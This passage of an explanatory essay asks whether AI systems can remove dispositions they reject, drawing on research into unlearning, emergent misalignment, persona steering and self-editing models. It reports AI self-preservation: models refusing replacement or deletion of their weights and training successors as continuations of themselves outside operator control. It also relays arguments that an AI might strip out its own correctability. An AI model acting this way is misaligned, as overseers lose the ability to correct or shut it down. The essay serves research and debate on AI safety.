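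The model still took shortcuts, so the tendency had not even been suppressed, but there was less evidence of it. Evidence about people has the same weakness where it relies on self-reports, as with the professors who claimed to answer every student's email.

### Knowledge that comes back

Developers sometimes want a model to lose dangerous knowledge, such as facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. "Unlearning" methods change the model's weights so that it does badly on the material it should forget and still does well on the rest. Developers use these methods because they can't simply find the facts in the weights and delete them.

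Researchers test whether the knowledge has really gone by trying to bring it back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a strict version of this test, in which researchers fine-tune the model on harmless material that doesn't contain the forgotten facts, then ask about those facts again. They can compare the result with a model that never saw the facts, which ideally should recover nothing. Psychologists studying smokers, for example, can't make this comparison because they can't observe the same person without a history of smoking.

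Most unlearned models fail this kind of test. In experiments reported in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods brought accuracy on the forgotten material below 40%, compared with about 35% for guessing. The researchers then retrained the models on similar but not identical material. Accuracy with most methods rose above 45% after one pass and to around 50% after five. The paper concludes that these methods mask knowledge rather than erase it. Accuracy with the paper's own method stayed below 40% throughout.

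The new material doesn't have to be very similar. In *BLUR* (2025), models that had unlearned biological knowledge from medical articles regained some of it after fine-tuning on harmless general text, and regained more when the text was more closely related. Extinguished fears can return in a similar way.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why models can recover removed knowledge. A model represents text as a long list of numbers, and most of the variation in those numbers lies along a few main directions. Existing methods mostly change the model along these directions, where the paper finds that changes are easy to undo. Its proposed method targets the smaller directions, where changes are much harder to undo, and the models recovered far less knowledge.

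Another method has come fairly close to removal. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) made a model forget five topics and then retrained it on two of them. On 60 questions about the other three topics, the model got three right after 200 steps of retraining and nine after 1,000. A model treated with a different method, meant to resist relearning, went back up to 58% on the paper's measure of knowledge.

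Some tests are too harsh to be informative. *BLADE* (2026) retrained models on the material they had forgotten, which weakened the forgetting produced by both its own method and a leading rival. Any model can learn facts it is taught, so some recovery would be expected even if the removal had been complete. A more informative test would measure whether the model relearned the facts faster than a model that had never known them could learn them.

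All of these experiments concern knowledge more than dispositions. A model may store facts about a virus quite differently from a tendency to flatter people, so the failure rates may not apply to dispositions. The method of testing still does, and few of the human studies included such determined attempts to bring back what had been removed.

### Misbehaviour that a few hundred examples reversed

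The best evidence that people can remove a disposition from a model comes from a tendency researchers had created themselves. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

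Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank. To find out why, the researchers used a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They:

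1. compared 2.1 million features before and after the bad training, and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most;
2. strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o to see whether it began to misbehave;
3. weakened the most effective ones in the misbehaving models to see whether they stopped.

The feature with the strongest influence was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". They propose that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training it on bad advice, the kind a villain would give, strengthened its imitation of a villain. The model then answered other questions as a villain would too.

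Wang and colleagues found that a misaligned model needed little further training to correct. After they fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, and that figure came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on a similar amount of good health advice, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5% misaligned.

Of the two repaired models, the one retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that secure code may have reversed the original training more fully, while health advice mainly suppressed its spread to other subjects. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps of retraining.

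It probably helped that the tendency was so new. GPT-4o had acquired it from 6,000 examples, after much longer training that had made it behave well, so it was more like a fear someone learned in a laboratory the day before than one they'd had since childhood. Wang and colleagues warn that light fine-tuning won't fix every kind of misbehaviour. For example, one of their models, a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer all requests, recommended suicide to some users without being asked. Fine-tuning this model on harmless text written by people made the problem worse.

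Later work supports the idea that features like the toxic persona affect misaligned behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting single features in misaligned models reduced misbehaviour almost to its normal level.

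### Turning down a trait, and what else changes

Adjusting a feature while a model runs leaves its weights as they were. A related technique, by Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), works with whole character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how it works. The researchers start with a description of a trait in plain language and collect a model's internal activity in two sets of answers, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. The difference between the two averages is a "persona vector":

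persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Developers can then strengthen the trait by adding a positive multiple of this vector to the model's activity as it produces an answer, or suppress it by adding a negative multiple. They can also monitor how strongly the vector is present to detect a trait that fine-tuning has introduced by accident. Other researchers have made ten such vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality trait, so developers have a way to reduce a trait such as neuroticism without training the model to behave calmly.

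Subtracting the vector is suppression in the sense used here, even when it works well, because the trait returns as soon as developers stop. Symptoms returned in the same way in the man whose brain stimulator ran out of power.

Strong adjustments also damage other abilities. When Wang and colleagues turned features up or down too far, the models became incoherent, so the researchers used the strongest setting that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. The reported success of steering therefore came with some loss of quality. Avoiding that loss would require a gentler setting, which might remove less of the misbehaviour.

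Unlearning can have side effects too, though they were small in one test that *BLADE* reports. An AI judge rated eight methods from 0 to 2 on how well a small model kept the knowledge it was supposed to keep. Seven scored between 1.81 and 1.85, and the eighth, which was second best at forgetting, scored 1.72. BLADE's own method made the model forget the most and scored 1.85, so forgetting more doesn't always mean losing more of the knowledge that should be kept. But the models had to forget only a small part of what they knew, and a test of factual questions can't detect a change in how well a model reasons or how willing it is to disagree, for example.

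### Models that describe and edit themselves

To remove a tendency by itself, a model would first have to notice it, and some evidence suggests that models can. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data about it, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. A later study by Betley and colleagues, *Tell me about yourself*, found that models are aware of behaviours they have learned (cited in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, 2025). But a model can describe a tendency accurately without rejecting it, just as Frankfurt's wanton can know that he has a craving without rejecting it.

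Some models can also help change their own weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes a system called SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes its own training examples from it, sometimes with instructions on how to train. Fine-tuning on these examples produces an updated model, which then answers questions without seeing the passage. The better its answers, the more the system rewards that way of writing examples. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's own examples worked better than ones written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

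Self-editing is direct self-modification in a limited sense. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but that in practice both SEAL and this follow-up let the model choose only training data and settings. The researchers also choose the task. The model finds a way to get better at answering questions, but the procedure gives it no reason to examine its traits and reject one.

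Two experiments from November 2026 gave models more choice, but only over text that guides their behaviour, not their weights. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. Stroganov told the models to become better or happier in some runs and gave them no goal in others.

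Across 54 runs, the models differed most in when they stopped. Two Claude models stopped on their own in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs and once reached 101 versions. The values in the prompts changed much less. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing for all six models, even after more than 100 revisions.

That stability is weak evidence that the models endorsed their trained tendencies. They began with an empty prompt, so they had nothing in it to discard, and Stroganov measured the prompts' content, not the models' behavior. In the runs about happiness, the models came closer to rejecting a disposition, because some statements in those prompts release the model from a pressure instead of stating a value. Even those statements would leave the model's training unchanged, and deleting the prompt would restore whatever it had altered.

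In the other experiment, *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), researchers assigned values such as openness or conservation to AI agents that write and improve programs. When the agents could revise these values in every round, they moved away from them, and the differences in performance between agents shrank to about a third of their previous size. On the test they were trying to do well on, agents that started with conservation did better than before, but those that started with openness, the more successful value, did worse.

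Whether a model accepts a change to itself may also depend on what it has learned to call "I". In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five models on short exchanges stating that the model is one particular thing, such as its weights or its preferences. They filtered out anything that expressed a wish or a value judgement. The models then read a proposal to end or replace that thing and decided whether to approve it.

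| What the model learned to call "I" | Proposal | Rise in refusals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | Replace them and delete every copy | 45 |
| The process now running | End it and start another | 52 |
| Its family of models | Retire the whole series | 27 |
| Its goal | Replace it with a different one | 8 |
| Its preferences | Replace them with a different set | 24 |

A model that had learned "I am my preferences" defended those preferences more often, although it wasn't trained on any claim that they were good. This is similar to a person saying "that's just who I am" about a bad temper. The models did not become more resistant to change in general, and they often became more willing to approve changes to things they hadn't learned to identify with.

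The choices were hypothetical, and none of the models had access to its own weights. The proposals also ruled out any difference in performance, so the models had no practical reason to prefer the replacement. Hao and Ho did not test what a model would do about a preference it had already judged bad.

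## Whether the human record applies to an AI that can change itself

None of the models in those experiments removed a tendency that it had itself rejected. Some writers on AI risk expect more capable systems to do so, and they worry about which tendencies those systems would remove.

### The argument that an AI will fix its own flaws

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect AIs to become able to remake themselves. They explain why in *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that today's AIs can't remake themselves at will any more than people can, because AIs don't understand their weights, just as people don't understand their neurons. But an AI might learn to edit its own weights, or design a successor that is easier to understand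 and edit. It would then probably improve itself, since being smarter helps with almost any goal.

An AI that can change itself would decide what counts as an improvement based on what it already wants. Soares and Yudkowsky point out that a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined will probably become more dangerous, not kinder. People may often become kinder as they grow wiser, but only because they already have kind impulses that reflection can strengthen. An AI might have to settle a conflict between two much stranger drives, and it would use other strange drives to do so.

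*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* compares an AI that can change itself with humans shaped by evolution. Natural selection built people to spread their genes, yet people who learn this don't devote their lives to donating sperm and eggs. They would rather love a few children. They judge themselves by the values they have, regardless of the process that produced them, and Soares and Yudkowsky expect an AI to treat its developers' intentions the same way.

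One argument is that an AI that can change itself will remove tendencies that hinder its goals but keep the goals themselves, even odd ones. An AI that keeps making overconfident predictions about biology experiments has a reason to correct this whatever its goals are, because bad predictions hinder nearly all of them. But an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall will notice on reflection that wanting this leads to more giant cheesecakes, which is a good result by its own standard.

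Their main example of something valuable that could be lost is curiosity, which they regard as a rough substitute for calculating what information is worth. Suppose an AI can use a method worth 10 points, or a new one that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16. Without more information, it should choose the first and get 10. If it could test the new method beforehand, it would get 16 half the time and 10 otherwise, an average of 13, so the test is worth up to 3 points. An AI that can do this calculation doesn't need an urge to find things out, and may remove that urge unless it has also come to value it for its own sake.

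The claim that an agent will judge itself by its own standards is hard to dispute, since it has no others to use. The prediction about curiosity and kindness is less certain because it depends on what those standards are. Soares and Yudkowsky describe how someone who has driven to the same shop a hundred times may grow fond of the drive and miss it after moving away. In people, a means to an end can become valuable in itself. If training has a similar effect on an AI, the AI could endorse its curiosity on reflection. They would reply that nobody knows how to ensure this, which is true, but it leaves open whether the AI would endorse its curiosity or reject it.

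### Can an AI do research without reconsidering its goals?

Soares argued that an AI might begin to question its goals well before it can edit its weights. Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, summarised their exchange about this in 2023 in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. They imagined a model about a thousand times larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Its developers train it briefly to act exactly like Alice, a researcher who works on alignment, the problem of getting AIs to do what people intend. Both agreed that a perfect imitation of Alice would be safe.

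Soares thinks the imitation would go wrong once the research became original. When a plan fails, a good researcher asks what she was really trying to achieve and whether she can achieve it another way. The same habit can lead her to conclude that she never cared about one of her goals for its own sake. A model that imitates this habit could end up with goals that nobody intended. It would tend to correct its mistakes in problem-solving, because it would notice that it was making no progress, but nothing comparable would correct a mistake about what to value.

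Soares was about 85% confident in this view. Karnofsky considered the danger possible but much less likely, though he accepted that someone who thought it through further might reasonably reach about 70%. His main doubts were that an AI might do excellent alignment research while being "dumb in many ways" and not especially reflective, and that it might not need much training to reliably avoid obviously terrible actions, which is a far lower standard than sharing all human values.

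Karnofsky proposed that Soares should change his mind if AIs trained by roughly the methods of 2023 became leading contributors to serious alignment papers while showing few signs of reflecting on their goals. Soares doubted that the signal would be clear, because people disagree about which alignment research is good. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models were doing a growing share of its AI research, which makes this test more relevant. But a model can do a large share of the work without supplying the kind of original insight the two men had in mind, so the report doesn't settle their disagreement.

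The change Soares describes is closer to re-endorsement than to removal, because reflection alters how the AI judges its trained tendencies and may leave all of them in place. The AI also doesn't need access to its weights for this. Soares said he meant new concepts and new ways of thinking, as when people do research, but he added that developers might let an AI try out changes to its own code and keep whatever worked.

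### The inference from people

Someone who finds the human record reassuring, or disappointing, might reason as follows:

1. Many people have a disposition that they reject and want to lose.
2. Many of them keep it for years, even after repeated attempts to remove it.
3. Rejecting a disposition is therefore not enough to remove it.
4. An AI that reflects on its tendencies will resemble people in the respects that make removal difficult.
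5. An AI may therefore also keep tendencies that it rejects.

The human evidence supports the first three claims well but can't support the fourth, because people fail to change for reasons an AI may not share, such as withdrawal, old cues and memories they can't access.

The four links between recognition and removal help to show where the comparison between people and AI holds. In the invented example of people with violent tempers, 3% ended up free of the temper. If direct access to the mechanism raised the last two shares, for succeeding and for lasting, to 90% each, that figure would rise to 24%. But if only 10% had rejected the temper, instead of 60%, it would be 4% even with that access. Powerful tools therefore matter most for the tendencies that an AI rejects and decides to change.

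### What an AI would reject

Training produces both an AI's tendencies and the standard it uses to judge them. If training rewards flattery, for example, the AI may learn both to flatter people and to think of flattery as kindness. It could then reflect indefinitely without finding a fault in its flattery. This is a more realistic form of the cheesecake problem, and greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily solve it.

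People's upbringing likewise shapes both their habits and their conscience. They still reject some of what they were taught, partly because they learned different things from different sources. A model's training is also mixed. Much of the writing it learns from condemns flattery, but later training may reward it. These two influences may well conflict, and the AI could settle the conflict either way.

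Stroganov's experiment provides some evidence about the standards that current models express. Curiosity was one of the values that the models kept writing into their instructions. One Claude model, told to make itself happier, cut its instructions from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It kept curiosity as a pleasure, not as a means to something else.

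This is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't refute Soares and Yudkowsky, who were predicting what a much more capable AI would do to itself. These models were only choosing words, and in at least one case the words had little connection with behaviour. Stroganov had a model compare answers from before and after 20 of GPT-4o's revisions, without telling it which were which, and the model never found a reliable difference.

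Asking a model what it would change about itself is weak evidence of what it prefers. When Soares and Yudkowsky asked the free version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, it said it wanted a better memory of past conversations and a more nuanced understanding of emotion. They gave this little weight because chatbots will also say they are hungry. They guessed that AIs did not yet really prefer to be different.

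Even when an AI's standard conflicts with one of its tendencies, the conflict may not bother it. Cravings are unpleasant, and people with phobias suffer from their fear, yet many of them never seek treatment. An AI might accurately describe a contradiction between its values and its behaviour and have no urge to resolve it. The argument from usefulness provides the missing motive only for some flaws. Poor predictions hinder an AI whatever its goals are, so it always has a reason to correct them. A stereotyped association may not hinder it at all, in which case it would have a reason to act only if it cared about fairness.

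### Why an AI might leave itself alone

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that a capable AI would have good reason not to change itself, because the changed version might not share its goals. He notes that talk of what an AI wants or fears can be metaphorical, since his argument needs only systems that act as if they had goals.

Suppose developers train an AI to make paper clips, and it learns to make them by bending metal. Because training rewarded the bending, the AI comes to value bending. It now considers training a better version of itself with the same reward. The better version might discover that casting clips in a mould is more efficient, and come to value casting. The developers would see this as an improvement, but the first AI would see it as a disaster, since its replacement would use up all the metal on casting.

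AIs do pick up goals in this accidental way. Salib describes one that researchers trained in a game where it could open a chest for each key it collected. The game rewarded it only for opening chests, but there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers put it in a game with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, though half were useless.

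An AI might try to avoid the problem by copying its real goals into the new version. It would have to find them first, and Salib points out that they are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. The AI has no special access to its own goals. Making exact copies of itself wouldn't necessarily help either. If it wants metal that it has bent itself, each copy will want metal that it, and not another copy, has bent, so the copies will compete.

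Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: self-improvement, recognising the risk, and making sure that a new version keeps its goals. Salib expects recognising the risk to be the easiest, since most people can follow the argument, and preserving goals to be the hardest. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a while at roughly human ability, at least if AIs can influence it.

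So far there is little sign of models refusing to do AI research, and they are doing more of it. This may be because they don't have the kind of goals Salib describes, because they haven't applied the argument to themselves, or because their developers make the decisions. Refusal also seems to depend on training. The models that Hao and Ho trained to regard their weights as themselves objected far more often to losing those weights.

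Salib was writing about gains in ability, and removing a single tendency is a smaller step than training a replacement, but the same worry applies. An AI that can't read its own goals can't be certain that an edit meant to stop it flattering people has left its honesty unchanged. A cautious AI might decide that removing an annoying tendency isn't worth the risk. People rarely have this reason for keeping a disposition, although some may hesitate to take a drug or have an operation because they fear becoming someone else.

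### Better tools than people have

Unlike a person, an AI with access to its weights could copy itself, change the copy and delete it if the result was bad. It could try thousands of changes in the time a smoker takes to make one attempt to quit. It has no body to go through withdrawal, and its developers can restore an earlier version exactly.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let an openly available model with 27 billion weights edit those weights by writing short programs. They blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning. It often failed maths problems because it kept writing when it should have stopped. In one answer it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit.

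In one session, the model compared its internal activity between answers that finished and answers that didn't. It first tried to weaken the difference in a late layer of the network, where the difference was largest, but tests showed that this made things worse. It then removed 5% of the difference in an early layer, and its accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. In eight later sessions, it withdrew its edit in five and submitted an edit in the other three. The best of these edits brought its accuracy to 63.8%.

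The concession that AIs can't remake themselves is therefore no longer quite true. But the researchers chose what the model should fix. They told it to reduce unfinished answers without lowering accuracy, and it didn't have to disapprove of anything to do that. The experiment is evidence about the third link, success, but not about whether an AI would reject a tendency or try to remove it. Rambling is also easier to measure than a disposition such as vanity.

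The model's understanding of itself was also patchy. In another task, Fan and colleagues replaced a small block of weights in a copy of the model with random numbers, which left the copy unable to solve anything. They told the model only that some values were wrong. It correctly identified the damaged part and limited the extreme values there, but it also made similar changes to 19 undamaged parts. The copy recovered to 33.0% accuracy, compared with 58.5% before the damage. Changing only the part the model had correctly identified would have brought accuracy to 55.0%.

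Smaller models from the same family did much worse. One with 9 billion weights added random noise to them and submitted the edit even though tests showed the harm. Its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero. Access to its own weights is dangerous for a system that can't edit them competently, although a backup makes such accidents far less serious for an AI than for a brain surgery patient.

Many easy attempts help only if the AI can tell which ones worked. Suppose it tries 1,000 edits, ten of which really remove a tendency, and its test passes all ten but also passes 5% of the rest by luck. About 60 edits will pass, but only ten will have worked. Repeating the test on those 60 with new questions would leave about twelve or thirteen, most of them real successes. Fan and colleagues included this kind of check in the eight later sessions, using problems that the model couldn't otherwise see.

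Left to themselves, the models in Stroganov's experiment never considered, in 631 notes explaining their decisions, that an apparent improvement might be due to chance. GPT-5.1's revisions made its answers worse in eight comparisons and better in three, with seven too close to call. The failure resembles that of people who feel they are making progress because they are trying. These models were from 2024 and 2025, and a newer one may well test itself more carefully.

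An AI could also test whether a disposition was gone more thoroughly than researchers can in people. Nobody could provoke a meditator 30,000 times, but an AI could provoke a copy of itself that often. If the copy never got angry, its chance of getting angry at any one provocation would be at most about 0.01%, assuming the provocations were independent and resembled those it would meet in use. The AI could also retrain the copy to see whether the tendency came back. Most attempts to make models forget knowledge have failed that test.

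### Keeping the change

An edited model weight stays as it is until someone changes it again, so an AI that has edited out a tendency doesn't have to keep up a treatment, as someone on a weight-loss drug does. In this respect it is more like the smokers who lost their urge to smoke after a stroke.

The tendency could still return if the AI is trained further. For example, a model that has removed its flattery will probably learn it again if people keep giving higher scores to flattering answers. Heroin users who come home from a clinic face a similar risk, because familiar places can trigger a relapse. A lasting change may require control over future training as well as over the weights.

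An AI that helps train its successor has some of that control. It could leave examples of flattery out of the training data, which may be easier than finding and removing the tendency in its own weights. The original model would still have the tendency, just as a mother who fears spiders still fears them after raising a child who doesn't, but this hardly matters to people who have to deal with the successor.

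Models may also use such influence to preserve themselves. Hao and Ho let models influence how a successor was built. Ordinary models left the successor under the operator's control 96% of the time. Models that had learned to identify with their goal or their preferences, which a successor can inherit, did so less than half the time. Those that identified with their goal trained the successor to be a continuation of themselves in 44% of cases, and those that identified with their preferences did so in 43%. A model that identifies with a trait is unlikely to leave it out of its successor, so letting models shape their successors may pass on more tendencies than it removes.

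Another difficulty is that repeated changes can alter the standard used to judge them. Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that self-modification is always one part of a system acting on another, and that the part making the change has to stay fixed while it does so. A person can use their values to judge their habits, but can't revise everything at once, because nothing would be left to judge the result.

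Perrier expresses this in algebra. Let U be an update to the system and D the system's way of telling things apart, which it uses to evaluate and recognise itself. Their commutator is:

[U, D] = UD − DU

This is zero when the order makes no difference, so that the update leaves the system's way of judging alone. If it isn't zero, the disturbance usually spreads to any self-description that depends on D. For example, if the self-description applies D twice, then:

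[U, D²] = [U, D]D + D[U, D]

When an AI uses flawed judgement to alter that same judgement, the flaw affects both the change and the AI's later assessment of it. Its description of itself is free of the flaw only if the two effects happen to cancel out. Such an AI might have no reliable way to tell whether it was still the same system or whether the flaw was gone.

An AI can still modify itself by holding its judgement fixed while it changes something else. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the model that wrote the edits kept its original weights throughout each session, and the edits affected only the copy it was testing. Perrier notes that the same choice arises for a program designed to rewrite itself only when it can prove the rewrite beneficial. Its builders must either stipulate a fixed standard of benefit or keep adding evaluators to check the previous ones, without end.

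The arrangement lasts until the edited copy takes over and begins to judge the next edit. If each takeover has a 99% chance of leaving the standard intact, the chance that it is still intact after 100 takeovers is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A backup offers less protection than it seems to, because the current version will use its new values to decide whether to restore the old one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports mathematical proofs that some idealised agents would preserve their goals under certain conditions. Whether language models would do so over many updates is an open question.

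Human values also drift, but slowly, and people have families, colleagues and laws to correct them. An AI could go through 100 revisions in a week.

### When the tendency keeps people safe

Developers try to train AIs to accept correction, tell the truth and let people shut them down. These are trained tendencies like any other, so an AI might keep them, lose them or come to reject them.

One worry is that a capable AI would classify its tendency to accept correction as a flaw. Being shut down gets in the way of almost any goal, so an AI that valued its goals more than human oversight would have the same reason to remove this tendency as to remove its bad predictions. Soares and Yudkowsky write that whatever progress developers had made "might be undone in an afternoon". Religious people who tried to change their sexual orientation failed for years, and many used that time to reconsider whether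 there was anything wrong with it. But an AI with good tools for changing itself could act on a mistaken judgement, such as Huckleberry Finn's belief that his own sympathy was wrong, before it or anyone else had found the mistake.

On the hopeful reading, an AI that endorses honesty and human oversight would use the same tools to protect both. It could also remove tendencies that developers have struggled to eliminate, such as taking shortcuts and hiding them. An AI unsure whether its values are right might welcome outside correction, as a sensible person asks a friend to tell them when they are being unfair. And if Salib is right that AIs will be wary of altering their goals by accident, this will protect good tendencies as well as bad ones.

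The worried reading seems stronger if an AI's goals conflict with oversight, and the hopeful one if training has given it a standard that supports oversight. Nobody can yet reliably check which is true of a particular model. Some people hope to avoid this problem by convincing an AI that it is already good, so that it rebuilds itself to match. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that an AI clever enough to rebuild itself would probably realize it was being tricked.

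Human failure offers little reassurance to anyone worried that an AI could remove its own safety tendencies. People keep dispositions they reject mostly because they don't try to change them, can't reach the mechanism, or relapse. An AI with access to its weights would be much less limited by the last two. Developers who want a safety tendency to survive therefore shouldn't rely on it being hard to remove. They can control who can edit the weights, test each new version on questions the AI has never seen, and require a person to approve any change to the standard the AI uses to judge itself.
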